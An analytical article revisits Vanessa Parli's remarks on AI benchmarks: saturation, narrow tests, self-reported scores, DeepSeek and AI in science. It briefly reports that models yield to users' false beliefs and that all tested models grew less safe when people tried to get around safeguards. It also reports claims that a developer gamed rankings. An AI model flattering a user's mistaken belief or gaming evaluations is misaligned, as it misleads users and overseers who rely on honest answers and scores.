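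Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger or harder tests, regular updates and rules for retiring old tests. They also mention broad frameworks like HELM as a way to see finer differences between models. Parli's interview combined two problems: tests that are too easy and tests that measure too little. Developers can avoid saturation by asking harder questions about the same skill, even if the test still doesn't cover bias or toxicity.

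### Progress since 2023

AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, in 2023 and 71.7% a year later, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025). Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 48.9 percentage points over the same period.

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the latest Index, reports continued gains. The best models improved by 30 points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, which its creators designed to be hard for AI. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer to complete tasks, accuracy rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance.

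The flat scores of 2022 therefore showed that the old tests were no longer informative, but they were weak evidence about whether AI would keep improving. Parli didn't claim otherwise, but "we cannot do much better" is easy to misread as a prediction about AI progress.

The newer tests are saturating too. MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, had become too easy to separate some leading models, so researchers released a harder version, MMLU-Pro, in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro were all within just over four points of each other. HAI now warns that tests meant to last for years can saturate in months. Parli was right about saturation, but its main cause now seems to be how fast the models are improving.

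### Do the tests measure what people want?

Parli's other complaint still applies. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), also from the latest Index, describes a test of whether models can tell knowledge from belief. Models handled a false statement well when another person believed it, but much worse when the user did. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. A chatbot could do very well on a science exam and still have this weakness, which matters a lot to someone asking about a medical theory they mistakenly believe.

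Several leading models earned good safety ratings on the AILuminate benchmark under normal use, but all the models tested became less safe when people deliberately tried to get around their safeguards. On an Arabic version of HELM, a model from the Arabic-speaking world outscored GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A test in English wouldn't reveal this weakness in the two models.

Stanford HAI also cites recent experiments that found the trade-offs Parli asked about in 2023. Training a model to improve one quality made it worse on another. For example, improving privacy reduced fairness, and improving safety reduced accuracy. HAI says there is still no framework for deciding how to balance these qualities.

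Almost all developers publish scores on tests of ability, but few do so for safety or fairness. According to AI News, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only leading model HAI tracked with published results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks. The companies test safety internally but rarely publish results on shared tests, so outsiders can't compare the models' safety.

Some better tests already exist, but companies can leave them out of their announcements, so better tests alone won't fix this. The broader tests are also harder to design, because people mostly agree on the right answer to a math problem but not on what counts as toxic or fair. Three years after Parli called for more attention to social factors, HAI says it still lacks the standardized data to track fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

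### "Grading their own homework"

When the 2025 Index came out, Tech Brew asked Parli whether there was something to the headlines about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, arriving sooner than expected. "It's very difficult to tell," she said in *Here are 3 big takeaways from Stanford’s AI Index report*, adding that the tools were improving at a faster rate.

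Her reasons for caution were that researchers disagreed about whether benchmarks were the best way to measure human intellect and that AI companies were "grading their own homework". Tech Brew paraphrased her as adding that no third-party organization vetted the companies' performance claims.

Taken literally, that was wrong. HAI researchers had been testing other organizations' models with HELM for at least two years. The Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, had rankings going back to May 2023. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, had been mentioned on the podcast Latent Space by January 2024.

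Parli knew about HELM, so she probably meant only that no outside body had to approve a company's results before the company published them. That was true then and is still true in late 2026. Outside testing is much more common now, and more countries have government-backed AI safety institutes, but companies can still choose which of their own scores to announce.

There are good reasons to want outside checks. Stanford HAI reports that some models have done worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using special versions of its Llama 4 model to climb the rankings, and said it may have trained the model on test questions. Meta disputed this.

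Outside rankings also have problems. HAI cites a study arguing that companies can privately test different versions of a model on the Arena, which could make the rankings less accurate. The study also found that training on extra data from the Arena improved results on tests based on the Arena.

Parli's criticism also applies to the report she manages. HAI takes some of the Index's scores from company papers, blog posts and product announcements, and says it assumes these are accurate. HAI could improve this fairly easily by marking which scores came only from the developer and which someone else had reproduced.

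HAI's figures on flawed benchmarks also need care. A headline finding in 2026 was that widely used tests had "error rates up to 42%", with the highest rate for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. But the chart labels the figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If that is the meaning here, 21 of those 50 questions were faulty, and the error rate for the whole test, which has more than 1,000 questions, could be far lower.

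### DeepSeek and AI for science

Tech Brew also asked about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had performed well against more expensive systems that January. "Scarcity drives innovation," Parli said, presumably referring to American limits on exports of advanced chips to China. She thought DeepSeek had probably inspired others to be more creative with their resources.

This is plausible. Unlike some older methods, R1's training method didn't need a second model to judge its answers, which made training simpler. But a company with plenty of chips would also benefit from cheaper training, so DeepSeek's success doesn't show that scarcity was the cause.

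According to Tech Brew, Parli also expected DeepSeek to encourage more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these have since lost some ground to the best closed models. The closed models' lead on the Arena fell from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, then grew to 49 by March 2026. These figures don't contradict Parli, because she predicted more open models, not that they would catch up.

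She was more enthusiastic about science, calling it "one of the more exciting areas of the report" and predicting that it would keep growing. It did, with AI-related publications rising by 26% to 28% in a year in each of the natural, physical and life sciences (Lynch, 2026, *Inside the AI Index*). HAI also split its science and medicine chapter in two for the 2026 edition.

More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Medicine also has the measurement problem Parli described in 2023. According to Lynch, nearly half of the more than 500 clinical AI studies in one review relied on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data.

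According to Stanford HAI's summary of her comments to Wired that April, she also said that academic work on AI was flourishing and improving in quality.

### Conversations with Ge Wang

In the 2023 interview, Parli asked how people want to work with AI. Six months later, she and Ge Wang began a series of public conversations on almost the same question. Stanford HAI's *HAI Vodcast with Ge Wang and Vanessa Parli* (2023) describes the first conversation, on October 4, as part of a three-part pilot combining a podcast, a seminar and a live audience. HAI later renamed the series *OffScript* and extended it to at least five episodes.

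In November 2023, Parli and Ge Wang interviewed James Landay and the historian Jessica Riskin about what people want from AI in research (Stanford HAI's *HAI Vodcast with Ge Wang*). In December they spoke with Srinija Srinivasan about creative work (Stanford HAI's *OffScript with Ge Wang and Vanessa Parli*). An episode on early childhood education followed in March 2024. That September they discussed the humanities with Christopher Manning, who works on language and AI, and the literary scholar Mark Algee-Hewitt.

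The text introducing the series is much more critical of the technology industry than Parli was in her interviews. It says people at Stanford risk living in a bubble where they assume more technology is the solution because technology is what they know. It argues that a lack of technology seldom causes the world's problems, and that even projects meant to do good often produce something only slightly more convenient. It also distinguishes intelligence, the means to get what you want, from wisdom, the ability to judge whether you should want it.

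HAI published this text without naming an author. Parli co-hosted the series and may well agree with it, but it isn't a statement of her own views.

### What she hasn't said

In her interviews with HAI and Tech Brew, Parli gave no date for AGI and no opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction, so she shouldn't be counted among either those who expect AGI soon or those who doubt it. Her most recent published comments on the pace of AI progress appear to be from April 2025.
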